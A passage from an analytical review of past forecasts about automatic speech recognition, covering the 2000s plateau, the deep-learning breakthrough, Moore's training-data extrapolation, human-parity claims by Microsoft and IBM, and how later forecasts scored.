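Most of the European projects' predictions can't be scored. For example, Fraser's "short to medium term" and RailTel's "millions of calls" have no deadline. The project plans do have deadlines, and the record on these is good. SUNDIAL finished a month late, and Verbmobil's prototype came early. But a consortium can usually finish on time if nobody has specified how well the result must work.

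Fraser also thought that telephone interpreting was "maturing to the point of being a practical possibility" for limited subjects. This was at least premature, since Waibel found no commercial service four years later. He correctly predicted that a general-purpose interpreting machine was still a very long way off, which remained true for the rest of the decade and well beyond.

The European Commission's vision became broader and vaguer. Its research call for 2003 and 2004 described "ambient intelligence", in which computers would be part of the everyday environment and people would use services through easy-to-use interfaces. *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* (Moore, 2005) quotes the passage, which gives no date and no test of ease of use. The closest dated forecast came from speech researchers in the ASRU surveys. In 1997 their average date for voice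 recognition being commonly available at home was 2010, and in 2003 it was 2016, so the date had moved back by as many years as had passed.

Moore's paper also gives forecasts with dates, which he made to discredit the method behind them. He calculated that recognisers needed to cut their errors to a fifth to compete with other ways of entering data, and he assumed that errors would fall by 10% a year, a commonly quoted rate.

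| Task | Date from the 10% trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 1995 | Missed; Moore said it was still unsolved in 2005 |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 2009 | Not clear |
| Conversational speech | 2012 | About five years late |
| Strings of digits | 2030 | Far too late |

The outcome for conversation depends on the starting point. Errors on telephone calls fell fivefold between the start of EARS in 2002 and IBM's 2017 test, though that test used different recordings. The digits entry is odd because recognisers already handled digits better than almost anything else. A fivefold cut takes just as long when errors are already rare, but it matters less.

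European announcements were still imprecise in 2008. *Taking computer chat to a whole new level* (2008) reported on TALK, an EU-funded project to let people speak to machines in everyday language instead of fixed commands. It said the results "could soon" let people talk to their car stereos and to equipment in the homes of wheelchair users. Twenty years earlier, SUNDIAL had set out to provide spontaneous conversation by telephone and had specified a vocabulary size and an end date.

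## Did anyone foresee the gains that deep learning brought?

Speech recognition improved much faster in the 2010s than in the decade before. Yu, Gong and colleagues, reviewing 25 years of research, date the change to about 2010 and credit deep learning, larger data sets and faster computing. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks, which are chains of simple calculations with adjustable weights. Researchers and critics wrote a good deal in the 2000s about what speech recognition needed next, but hardly any of them suggested deep learning.

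### The plateau

NIST's tests showed clear progress in the 1990s. On broadcast news, for example, the best error rate fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. On telephone conversations, the EARS contractors reduced the error rate to 17.4% in 2003, but progress then slowed. *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2011) concluded from the first three ASRU surveys that researchers saw progress as slow and the future as "generally no nearer" than before.

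The plateau is partly a gap in the measurements. In the NIST error history that Huang and colleagues reproduce, the yearly results stop in 2006, and the next point is for a 2012 system. DARPA had moved on to translating Arabic and Chinese, so there was less reason to keep measuring errors on English telephone calls. In 2009, a reader of the chart could see that the curves had flattened but couldn't tell whether they had stayed flat.

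### "Rest in Peas"

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared in his essay *Rest in Peas* that progress in speech recognition was over. He wrote that accuracy had peaked at 80% in 2001, compared with up to 98% for people. Researchers had about a million words of digital text to learn from in the 1980s, and Google had published a trillion by 2006, but accuracy had stopped improving. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon checked in 2006 and found no change.

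Fortner's explanation was that recognisers choose the likeliest words, but the meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unlikely ones, so they fail on the words that matter most. Attempts to give computers grammar or word meanings had stalled too. In 2005 Microsoft shelved MindNet, which worked out word meanings from dictionary definitions. Fortner concluded that machines would need artificial intelligence before they could recognise speech, whereas Alan Turing had hoped in 1950 to teach a machine English as a route to intelligence.

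Some of his facts were wrong. The EARS teams cut telephone errors by more than a third between 2002 and 2003, so accuracy had not stopped improving in 2001. He gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone conversations among its 2003 tests.

The weak point of Fortner's argument is that he saw more data stop helping one family of models and concluded that it could not help any. A model with few adjustable parts stops improving once it has enough examples to set them, but a larger or different model may go on learning from the same data. Yu and colleagues make this point about the later progress, writing that more data alone may not improve performance but does so markedly when the models grow as well.

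Replies to Fortner came quickly. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* noted that he was mostly describing stagnation in accuracy. A reader of EconLog (2010) pointed to a widely shared rebuttal by Jeff Foley, who argued that speech recognition was still progressing. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the telephone-dialogue company SpeechCycle, wrote the most detailed reply, *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in Speech Technology. He argued that an accuracy figure means nothing without context and said that tuned commercial systems got above 90%. He also said that DARPA had redirected its money after the September 2001 attacks but had not given up on speech.

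Pieraccini was defending the usefulness of imperfect tools, which doesn't answer Fortner's claim that accuracy on open conversation had stopped improving. But he ended by forecasting that if universities kept teaching the subject, "some smart kid" would find "a smarter recipe", and then maybe a recogniser closer to HAL would follow. Of these writers, he came nearest to predicting what happened, since Huang and colleagues credit the University of Toronto, along with Microsoft, with pioneering deep learning for speech. His forecast would have been hard to act on, though, because it gave no date or method and was qualified by a "maybe".

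### What leading researchers prescribed in 2009

A year before Fortner's essay, seven senior researchers published a research agenda in two parts, beginning with *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009). The agenda grew out of two US government workshops in November 2006 and February 2007, so some of its ideas were already over two years old.

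They proposed six "grand challenges", each a programme of three to five years:

- recognising everyday speech in any room, accent or style
- moving quickly to languages with little recorded data
- systems that keep learning after release
- noticing when a speaker uses a word the system doesn't know
- borrowing methods from the way the brain handles speech
- understanding spoken passages as well as a child in the first three years of school

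The second part, *Updated MINDS Report on Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 2* (2009), deals with methods. The group thought the HMM's main weakness was its assumption that each brief slice of sound is independent of the slices around it once the model's hidden state is known. In real speech, neighbouring slices are related because the mouth moves smoothly and the speaker's voice stays the same from one moment to the next. The group suggested modelling the path that speech sounds follow over time, or matching new speech directly against stored examples, and also wanted to put substantial linguistic knowledge into the systems.

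Their list of promising developments in machine learning includes graphical models, conditional random fields and several other techniques, but not neural networks. They knew about neural networks, since the first part describes useful earlier work with them. The agenda left out deep networks even though one of the seven, Li Deng of Microsoft, was a co-author three years later of the paper in which four research groups jointly announced the success of deep networks.

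Other parts of the agenda have aged better. The group called more training data the "single simplest, best way" to improve a recogniser on a given task. They noted that the internet had huge amounts of everyday speech, some with rough transcripts such as subtitles, and mentioned a project to collect a million hours. They also warned that processors would get faster mainly by doing many calculations at once, and that designers of speech software had largely ignored this.

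Fortner quoted the agenda's statement that nobody can collect separate data for every type of speech, and treated it as an admission of defeat. In that passage, Baker and colleagues were arguing for systems that could adapt from a few examples. A page later they asked for much more data.

One of their forecasts, in the second part, was that machines would get better at foreign accents "only after" researchers understood how people process speech. This turned out to be wrong, as recognisers have since improved on a wide range of speakers, mainly because developers trained them on more varied speech.

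### Eighty-five interviews

In *Ouch*, a talk transcribed on SuperLectures, Cohen and Wegmann (2013) reported a survey of what speech researchers thought was wrong in their field. Jordan Cohen's team interviewed about 85 people aged 35 to 70, mostly in research or development, starting with people they knew and asking each one whom to call next. The survey was part of a project at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, whose senior members included Nelson Morgan, another co-author of the 2009 agenda.

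People mostly blamed two parts of the recogniser, the handling of natural language and the modelling of sounds. Their third complaint was brittleness, meaning a system that works in one setting fails badly in a slightly different one. They had tried nearly every remedy, and many had found rewriting pronunciation dictionaries a waste of time.

The sample leans towards the organisers' acquaintances, and Cohen said they had hoped to find evidence that would persuade the government to fund speech research. Even so, the respondents' pessimism is striking for 2013, when the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2013) announced a workshop on deep learning and said that deep learning had beaten the previous best approaches to modelling both sounds and language.

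Steven Wegmann's half of the project measured the HMM's weakness. He made artificial recordings by drawing slices of real speech at random from those assigned to each state of the model. Because he drew each slice independently, the recordings satisfied the HMM's independence assumption, and a simple recogniser got only about 2% of words wrong. When he drew whole runs of neighbouring slices, which preserved the links within a state, errors rose to about 12%. Preserving the links within whole speech sounds roughly doubled the error rate, and preserving them within words nearly doubled it again.

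The false assumption of independence thus accounted for most of the errors when training and test recordings matched. The other standard simplification, that slices follow a mixture of bell curves, did little harm. An HMM user in the audience objected that people had been building models without the independence assumption for years, and that these models always did worse when used on their own. Wegmann answered that the field had also given up on neural networks twenty years earlier, and they were now back.

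### When would the old methods go?

The ASRU surveys asked about replacing the standard methods. The table gives Moore and Marxer's figures for the median year in each survey, with the share of "never" answers in brackets.

| Statement | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recognisers have completely abandoned n-grams | 2100 (47%) | 2045 (35%) | 2030 (9%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most recognisers have completely abandoned HMMs | 2040 (41%) | 2033 (29%) | 2025 (9%) | 2025 (0%) |
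| Deep networks replace all major components | Not asked | Not asked | 2022 (20%) | 2025 (0%) |

The 2003 median of 2100 reflects an almost even split between "some day" and "never", not a typical expectation that n-grams would last a century. Moore and Marxer evidently count "never" as later than any date, because statements with more than half "never" answers have a median of "never". Since 47% said "never", the median falls near the very end of the dated answers, and about 94% of the people who gave a date chose 2100 or earlier.

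Dissatisfaction with HMMs and n-grams was growing before deep learning arrived. Survey respondents in 2009 expected HMMs to fall out of use seven years earlier than respondents in 2003 had, and n-grams 55 years earlier, though they expected most applications to arrive later. The 2009 agenda also suggests this dissatisfaction, but the typical respondent still expected HMMs to last for more than twenty years.

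By 2015 hardly anyone said "never". Respondents that year were a little too hopeful about deep networks, since the predicted date for the networks to replace every component later slipped from 2022 to 2025. Only 21 people answered in 2021, though, so the three-year shift could be chance. It is hard to say exactly when any of the three statements came true, because nobody counts all the recognisers in use and "completely" is a strong word.

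### What changed between 2009 and 2012

The first successful systems kept the HMM and replaced one part of it. A recogniser cuts speech into slices of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each slice *x* and each state *s* of the HMM, it needs the probability of that sound given that state, P(x | s). Until about 2010 it got this from a mixture of bell curves for each state. In the new systems a deep network looked at the slice and several neighbours on each side and estimated the reverse, P(s | x), the probability of each state given the sound. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

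P(x | s) = P(s | x) × P(x) / P(s).

P(x) drops out, as it did in IBM's formula, so the recogniser only has to divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to a state that makes up 3% of speech and 0.3 to one that makes up 1%. The scores are 20 and 30, so the sound is better evidence for the rarer state. The rest of the recogniser could work as before, so researchers could reuse decades of HMM software.

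Because the network sees several slices together, it can use some of the links between them that Wegmann found so harmful to ignore. Yu and colleagues add that each training example affects a large share of a network's weights, so the network makes better use of a large data set. Training a network takes an enormous number of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do in parallel. Video games had made these processors cheap.

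In 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly published results comparing deep learning systems with conventional ones trained on the same data.

| Test | Hours of training speech | Errors with bell curves | Errors with deep network | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, NIST's 2003 recordings | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Telephone calls, NIST's 2000 recordings | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
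| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Voice search (share of whole requests wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |

Cutting the error rate on telephone calls by a third was remarkable after years of slow progress, but the baseline was a fairly simple recogniser. The EARS contractors had reached 17.4% in 2003 with no limit on computing time, and by 2012 an older-style system trained on 2,000 hours got 18.6% on the first of these tests. In 2011 and 2012, the network matched the best older methods with far less data and effort. The gains on broadcast news and YouTube were much smaller, and someone following only those tests might not have noticed a turning point.

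The improvement continued as networks and data grew. According to Speech Technology, IBM's error rate on telephone calls fell to 5.5% in 2017, from 6.9% about a year earlier. The company credited deep learning and faster processors.

### From hybrids to single networks

In 2014, most of the best systems still used n-gram language models, according to Huang and colleagues. Over the following years, researchers replaced the remaining parts with "end-to-end" models, in which one network turns sound into text.

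In one early design, the network chooses a letter or a blank for every slice of sound. A program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "c c – a a – t" becomes "cat". Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so, as with the HMM, nobody has to mark where each sound begins.

A later design has two halves, an encoder that turns speech into a series of lists of numbers and a decoder that writes the text piece by piece. For each piece, the decoder weighs which parts of the sound matter most and takes into account the text so far. It therefore learns which words tend to follow which, a job n-grams used to do. At first both halves used recurrent networks, which make poor use of graphics processors because they process a sequence in order. Yu and colleagues explain that transformers, a type of network that handles all positions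 in parallel, removed this obstacle.

The 2009 agenda recommended designing systems with more linguistic knowledge, but the systems that succeeded contained less of it. End-to-end models have no pronunciation dictionary, list of speech sounds, or programmed grammar.

### How many hours would a machine need?

Roger Moore made the most quantitative forecast of the period. In *There's No Data Like More Data*, and again two years later in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), he asked how much speech a recogniser would have to train on to equal a human listener.

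He started from published experiments in which Lori Lamel and colleagues had trained one recogniser on increasing amounts of broadcast news. With 8 hours of machine-transcribed speech it got 26.4% of words wrong, and with 140 hours 21.0%. Moore noticed that the errors fell in a straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of the hours. In other words, each tenfold increase in data removed about the same number of percentage points. For these two measurements the number is

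(26.4 − 21.0) / log₁₀(140 / 8) = 5.4 / 1.24 ≈ 4.3 points.

Removing the remaining 21.0 points would take about 4.8 more tenfold increases (21.0 / 4.3). That comes to nearly 10 million hours, Moore's upper estimate. His lower estimates came from a second set of experiments by the same group and depend heavily on which measurements the line passes through.

| Measurements | Points removed per tenfold increase | Hours needed for zero errors |
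|---|---|---|
| Machine transcripts, 8 to 140 hours | 4.3 | About 10 million |
| Human transcripts, 33 to 123 hours | 4.7 | About 800,000 |
| Human transcripts, 1 to 123 hours | 7.3 | About 35,000 |

The last row shows how the method can go wrong. The first few hours of training help so much that a line including them falls too steeply. Moore sensibly based his published range for the second experiment, 600,000 to 800,000 hours, on the later measurements. But he was still extending results from under 150 hours across several further tenfold increases, and a straight line can't hold indefinitely because it would eventually predict fewer than zero errors.

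Moore estimated that a child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech by the age of ten and an 80-year-old about 150,000. He calculated that a recogniser would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening, which he considered a "fantastic amount". He concluded that more data alone was not a satisfactory route to human performance. The field needed a new approach that would make errors fall faster as data grew.

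Less than twenty years later, companies had the data. Yu and colleagues say that large systems in 1998 were trained on a few hundred hours of speech, while by 2023 training on 100,000 hours was not unusual and some sites used more than a million. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of speech from the internet that came with transcripts, about two thirds of it in English. A 2023 version was trained on five million hours, four million of them transcribed by an earlier Whisper.

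Those amounts are inside Moore's range, but errors have not reached zero. In March 2026 the best average error rate on the public ranking of English recognisers was still 5.42%. Human transcribers also make errors, and if they get 2 to 4% of words wrong, as NIST's chart of benchmark results suggests, Moore's upper line reaches their error rate at roughly one to three million hours of training speech. At Whisper's 680,000 hours, the line gives 5%, which is close to what good modern systems achieve on mixed material. The match is partly luck, because the line describes broadcast news and a type of recogniser that nobody now uses.

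Moore was right that machines would need far more speech than a child hears and that methods had to change. In 2001 he called for "more structured models", which doesn't describe deep learning well, but by 2003 he had changed this to methods that make better use of data, which does. He was wrong to think that a few million hours of speech was too much to be practical.

### Three ways to forecast from 2009

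A forecaster in 2009 could have extended the error curve, looked for the missing idea, or projected the growth of data and computing. Extending the curve gives different answers depending on which years are used. If the flat trend since 2003 had continued, telephone error rates would have stayed near 17%. If they had resumed their long-run decline of about 10% a year, they would have fallen from 17.4% to 5.5% in eleven years, which means by 2014 counting from 2003, or by 2020 counting from 2009. IBM reached 5.5% in 2017.

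A forecaster in 2009 could have projected the growth in data from two figures. Large systems used roughly 200 to 500 hours in 1998, and the EARS teams had about 2,000 by 2004, a four- to tenfold increase in six years. If data kept growing at that rate for three more six-year periods, it would reach between 130,000 and 2 million hours in 2022. For that much data, Moore's upper line gives error rates of 3 to 8%.

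| Method | Forecast available in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent error curve | Telephone errors stay near 17% | 5.5% in 2017 |
| Extend the long-run error curve | 5.5% between 2014 and 2020 | 5.5% in 2017 |
| Name the missing idea | A better model than the HMM, perhaps drawn from brain science; median date for abandoning HMMs 2033 | Deep networks inside HMM systems by 2011, then end-to-end models |
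| Extend the inputs | 130,000 to 2 million hours of training speech by 2022, with errors of 3 to 8% | Whisper with 680,000 hours; best average of 5.42% in 2026 |

The experts who looked for the missing idea knew the most about the subject. They identified a real fault in the HMM but still didn't know what would replace it, how much errors would fall or when. Wegmann's experiment might even have drawn a reader's attention away from the bell curves, the part that deep networks replaced first.

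Extrapolating the inputs worked best, though hindsight helped. The trend is weak because it rests on only two data points, and the calculation assumes that recognisers would keep benefiting from data as they had in 2000. Fortner thought they had already stopped. The calculation also does not predict the sudden improvement of 2011. Moore already had the straight line and the number of hours in 2003, but he compared the hours with a human lifetime, which made them look absurd, and did not consider how fast the supply of recorded speech was growing.

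## When did machines transcribe speech as well as people?

Microsoft was the first company to claim that its system could transcribe conversation as well as people. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that the system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on telephone calls that NIST had used as a test in 2000. Five years earlier, deep networks had got 16.1% of words wrong on calls from the same test. The team beat its own goal by years, according to Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity*. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, told Speech Technology that five years earlier he would not have thought it possible.

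### How many errors do people make?

The NIST test has two parts. In Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss a set topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has about 21,000 words, so a tenth of a percentage point in error rate is about 21 words.

IBM published its own measurements in March 2017, and its human transcribers did much better than Microsoft's.

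| Transcriber | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's contractor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | Not reported |
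| IBM's system, 2020 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

Microsoft's measurements put machines level with people on both Switchboard and CallHome calls. IBM's put them close to people on Switchboard but far behind on CallHome, where *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) called parity "a distant dream".

The two companies had measured human accuracy differently. Microsoft already paid a contractor to transcribe dozens of hours of speech at a time, and one week it added the NIST recordings to the batch without comment. One person typed and a second corrected. They heard short clips from one side of the call, as the machine did. IBM's contractor, Appen, knew about the experiment, chose people with a good record and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts. Three of them worked independently, spending 12 to 14 hours on each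 hour of speech, and a fourth checked the results. IBM then reported the error rate of the transcriber who had made the fewest errors on this test.

In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Microsoft's Stolcke and Droppo (2017) accepted that IBM had made the more thorough effort at human transcription. They thought IBM's transcribers might have done better on CallHome because they could hear whole conversations and get used to the speakers. Much of the difference came from omissions, which look more like haste than misunderstanding. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber.

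The ASRU statement is about when accuracy will equal that of the average human transcriber, and neither company's figure quite measures that. The average of IBM's three transcribers comes closer. On Switchboard, IBM's system already made fewer errors than the average for their unchecked transcripts, and by August 2017 Microsoft's made fewer than the average for their checked transcripts. On CallHome, no system in the table matched either average until 2020, when Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020), in *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model...*, reported an error rate of 7.8%, which equals the average for the unchecked transcripts but is worse than the average for the checked ones.

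More effort would lower human error further. Before these experiments, researchers commonly cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes speech recordings, found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words in a similar set of calls, while quick transcribers disagreed on 9.6%. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) concluded in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* that human performance varies with effort.

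IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this and found that Microsoft's system got 5.9% of words wrong for the speakers it had trained on and 7.5% for the other four. But human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, got 6.0% and 7.7% wrong, so the four were probably just harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage for the machine.

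Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a 2017 conference pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the machine. They picked out the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials (53%), hardly better than guessing. The machine's most distinctive mistake was to write "uh-huh" for "uh". People rarely confuse the two, because "uh" signals that the speaker wants to continue and "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue.

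### Errors in the answer key

By 2020 a system could transcribe speech this well without waiting for the whole utterance. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, reported a word error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard with a delay of one second. A year later Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reported another record and wrote that they were "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark".

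Part of that limit came from the scoring. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) found that NIST's software had split every contraction in the reference transcripts into separate words, so "I'm" became "I am" and one misheard contraction could count as two errors. After they hired a linguist to correct the transcripts and adjusted the scoring rules, the error rate of IBM's record system dropped from 4.3% to 2.3%. Two paid human transcription services, scored the same way, got 4.3% and 4.8%.

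IBM's system had an unrealistic advantage, because the test's rules let researchers use recordings already cut into utterances. Faria and colleagues therefore also sent uncut five-minute recordings to four commercial services. Microsoft's got 4.5% of words wrong, Amazon's 5.0%, Google's 6.4% and an older IBM model 9.7%. By early 2022, a commercial product costing about three cents a minute was as accurate on calls between strangers as human transcription services charging $1.25 and $2.75 a minute.

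### Brundage's 60% forecast

In January 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made one of the few speech forecasts to include both a probability and a test. He gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year. He meant that machines would get better than human results on most recognised benchmarks, for example seven out of ten that experts might suggest. They would have to beat the average person and compete with teams of people.

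A year later Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, resolved the forecast as false. It had a Brier score of 0.36 (0.6²), worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He scored 0.22 over all his forecasts for the year. He did best where he could extrapolate numbers and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts, and he put speech in the second group. He wrote that he had been too impressed by one expert's confidence about 18 months earlier.

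He relied on the absence of claims from the leading laboratories and on a recent argument that the problem remained unsolved, rather than on his own test, which called for experts to propose ten benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks could have mattered a great deal. Xiong and colleagues had written in 2016 that machines already equalled people on carefully read newspaper text and on small vocabularies in noise, so machines might have come close to parity on seven benchmarks if the list had been full of such tasks. "False" is still the better verdict, because the best human transcriber in IBM's study made a third fewer errors on CallHome than IBM's system, and laboratories had hardly begun to claim parity on accented speech or meetings.

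*Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a blog post from October 2017, compares claiming human-level recognition based on Switchboard to claiming that a self-driving car drives as well as a person after testing it in one town on a sunny day. It notes that a 5% word error rate could in principle put a mistake in every 20-word sentence. In results from the Chinese company Baidu, machines fell further behind people as noise increased. The human transcribers did badly on non-American accents, but the post suggests this was because most of them were probably American.

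The post also predicted that more training data probably wouldn't solve the problem of accents on its own, since nobody could collect enough transcribed speech for every dialect. Brundage guessed differently. He noted that training sets had stayed at around 20,000 hours since 2016 and thought a few hundred thousand hours or more might show whether extra data was enough. OpenAI ran something close to that test in 2022, when it trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. Accuracy on accented speech improved a good deal, though not evenly.

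### Accents in a noisy room

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning experts about a harder goal, matching an ordinary person at writing down what speakers with "a variety of accents" say in "a noisy environment". The survey counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to become feasible with a given probability. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%, or 2021, 2026 and 2036. The other half estimated the probability that the task would be feasible within a given number of years. Their medians were 65% within 10 years and 95% within 20, so this group was slightly more optimistic, although on most questions in the survey, asking for probabilities rather than years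 produced later forecasts.

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged that the milestone had been met by February 2023. He rounded down to the nearest probability the experts had given, so he treated their forecast as 10%. This gave them a Brier score of 0.9², or 0.81, on this question. If he had judged the milestone unmet, their score would have been 0.01. His judgement therefore worsened their overall Brier score across his 32 questions by 0.025, to 0.21.

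One commenter on his article planned to mark the milestone false, thinking it required a machine to match the best human transcribers. Levermore correctly answered that the question is about a typical human, and added that Whisper came close to professionals. Another commenter ran Whisper on a noisy recording of accented speech and thought an ordinary listener would have done slightly better.

The first commenter had relied on an article by Ian Beaver in *AI Magazine* (2022), which collects error rates from outside the standard benchmarks: 14 to 18% on podcasts with native English speakers, 32 to 59% for non-native speakers and 78 to 89% for people with speech disorders. These figures show that the services often failed their users, but not that typical people would have done better, because Beaver gives no human error rates for the same recordings.

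Later experiments did test people and machines on the same recordings. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports a test in which 20 people transcribed English sentences mixed with noise and could replay each recording. They got 85.6% of words right, against 95.0% for Nvidia's Parakeet and 94.1% for a recent version of Whisper. The English version of one of Whisper's smallest models, released in 2022, got 85.9%, so a machine could already match ordinary listeners in this kind of noise by the time Levermore gave his verdict.

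The advantage is smaller in more realistic noise. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared Whisper with native British listeners. According to Aldholmi's (2026) summary in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, the largest Whisper model beat the listeners in most types of noise but only equalled them in pub noise. Aldholmi also describes an experiment closer to the survey's wording, with second-language English in noise. Of four systems, only the large Whisper model matched or beat people, and only in fairly mild noise.

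None of these experiments covers the milestone exactly, since "a variety of accents" and "a noisy environment" could mean many things. But the milestone counted as "feasible" once a laboratory was within a year of success, which moves the date earlier. Levermore's rating of "true" in February 2023 was a little generous but defensible, and the case for it has grown stronger since. Anyone who requires heavy noise, or every common accent, could still reasonably mark it false.

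### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Error rates on the public ranking maintained by Srivastav and colleagues depend on the material as much as on the system. In March 2026 the best average error rate was 7.32% on long English recordings and 5.42% on short clips. The best average on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese was 2.67%, but those recordings are of people reading aloud, while much of the English is spontaneous. The figures therefore do not show that machines transcribe those languages better than English.

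Meetings remain hard to transcribe because people interrupt one another and sit far from the microphone. Switchboard avoided both problems by recording each speaker separately. Microsoft's project page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls parity a moving target and lists conversations among people who know each other, meetings, noise and distant microphones as harder goals. Saini and colleagues found high error rates in a simulated noisy room, but people would miss words there too, so these results don't show that recognisers do worse than listeners.

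Accents still affect the accuracy of even large systems. *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025) cites research in which Whisper transcribed American and Canadian speakers more accurately than British and Australian ones. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that accuracy for people speaking English as a second language depends on their first language.

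Languages with less training data lag further behind. One model from Meta covers more than 1,600 languages, but it ranked 53rd of 86 systems on English, with an error rate of 8.14%. For Arabic, Aldholmi cites error rates above 40% in quiet conditions for some models. He got much better results when he played carefully spoken Arabic sentences, mixed with the noise of passengers boarding a plane, to people and to Whisper.

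| Listener | Words right, mild noise | Words right, severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 98% | 85% |
| Sighted people with normal hearing | 95% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 55% |
| Hearing-impaired people, without hearing aids | 80% | 25% |

The difference between Whisper and sighted listeners was not statistically significant, but the experiment used only 40 sentences and 20 sighted listeners, so it could easily have missed a small difference. The sighted listeners were university students in their early twenties. Whether Whisper matches a typical human in severe noise therefore depends on which listeners it is compared with.

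People and machines also make different kinds of errors. In Aldholmi's results, sighted listeners left out 19% of the words and added 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and added 19%. UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, reports the same tendency in Patman and Chodroff's experiment. When people could not hear a whole sentence, they wrote down fragments, while Whisper tended to fill the gaps with grammatical but completely wrong information. Whisper's errors are harder for a reader to notice because the sentences look complete.

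Average accuracy can hide the worst cases of invented text. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, and in one recording it made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues scored any such transcript as 0% accurate instead of far below zero, which raised Whisper's average. Whisper also often adds words that nobody said when it is given sample text to make it keep hesitations such as "um", according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*.

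### Which date to use

The defensible dates run from 2016 to some time after 2026.

| Test | Date | Forecasts it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between strangers, against routine professional transcription | October 2016 | The long-run decline in telephone errors, which pointed to 2014–2020 |
| The same calls, against the average of IBM's checked transcribers | August 2017 | The same |
| Calls between friends and family, against IBM's unchecked average | 2020 | None of the dated forecasts here |
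| Clear commercial calls or English in noise, against paid transcribers or ordinary listeners | 2022 | The 2016 survey, though earlier than its median |
| A variety of English accents in noise, against ordinary listeners | 2023 to 2026 | The 2016 survey's 50% chance by 2026 |
| Most speakers, rooms and languages, without invented text | Not by December 2026 | Possibly the ASRU median of 2030 |

If the ASRU statement needs a single date, 2022 is the best choice for English. By then machines had matched average transcribers on both kinds of telephone call, a commercial service had matched them on uncut recordings, and Whisper handled noise about as well as ordinary listeners. Choosing 2017 would mean treating 21,000 words of conversation between strangers as a test of speech in general.

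The median answer from researchers at the 2021 workshop was that the statement would come true in 2030. If they had telephone calls in mind, they were predicting something that had already happened. But they knew about the parity claims, so they probably meant accuracy in ordinary conditions, in which case 2030 could still be right. Brundage's forecast is false on every row of the table, because it was about most benchmarks and the two results from 2016 and 2017 cover only one kind of recording.

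The 2016 survey is harder to fault. Success in 2023 would fall between its 10% and 50% dates, and success in 2026 would match its median. Even if machines had not succeeded by the end of 2026, that would be consistent with a 50% forecast.

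## Which forecasts about spoken conversation with machines came true?

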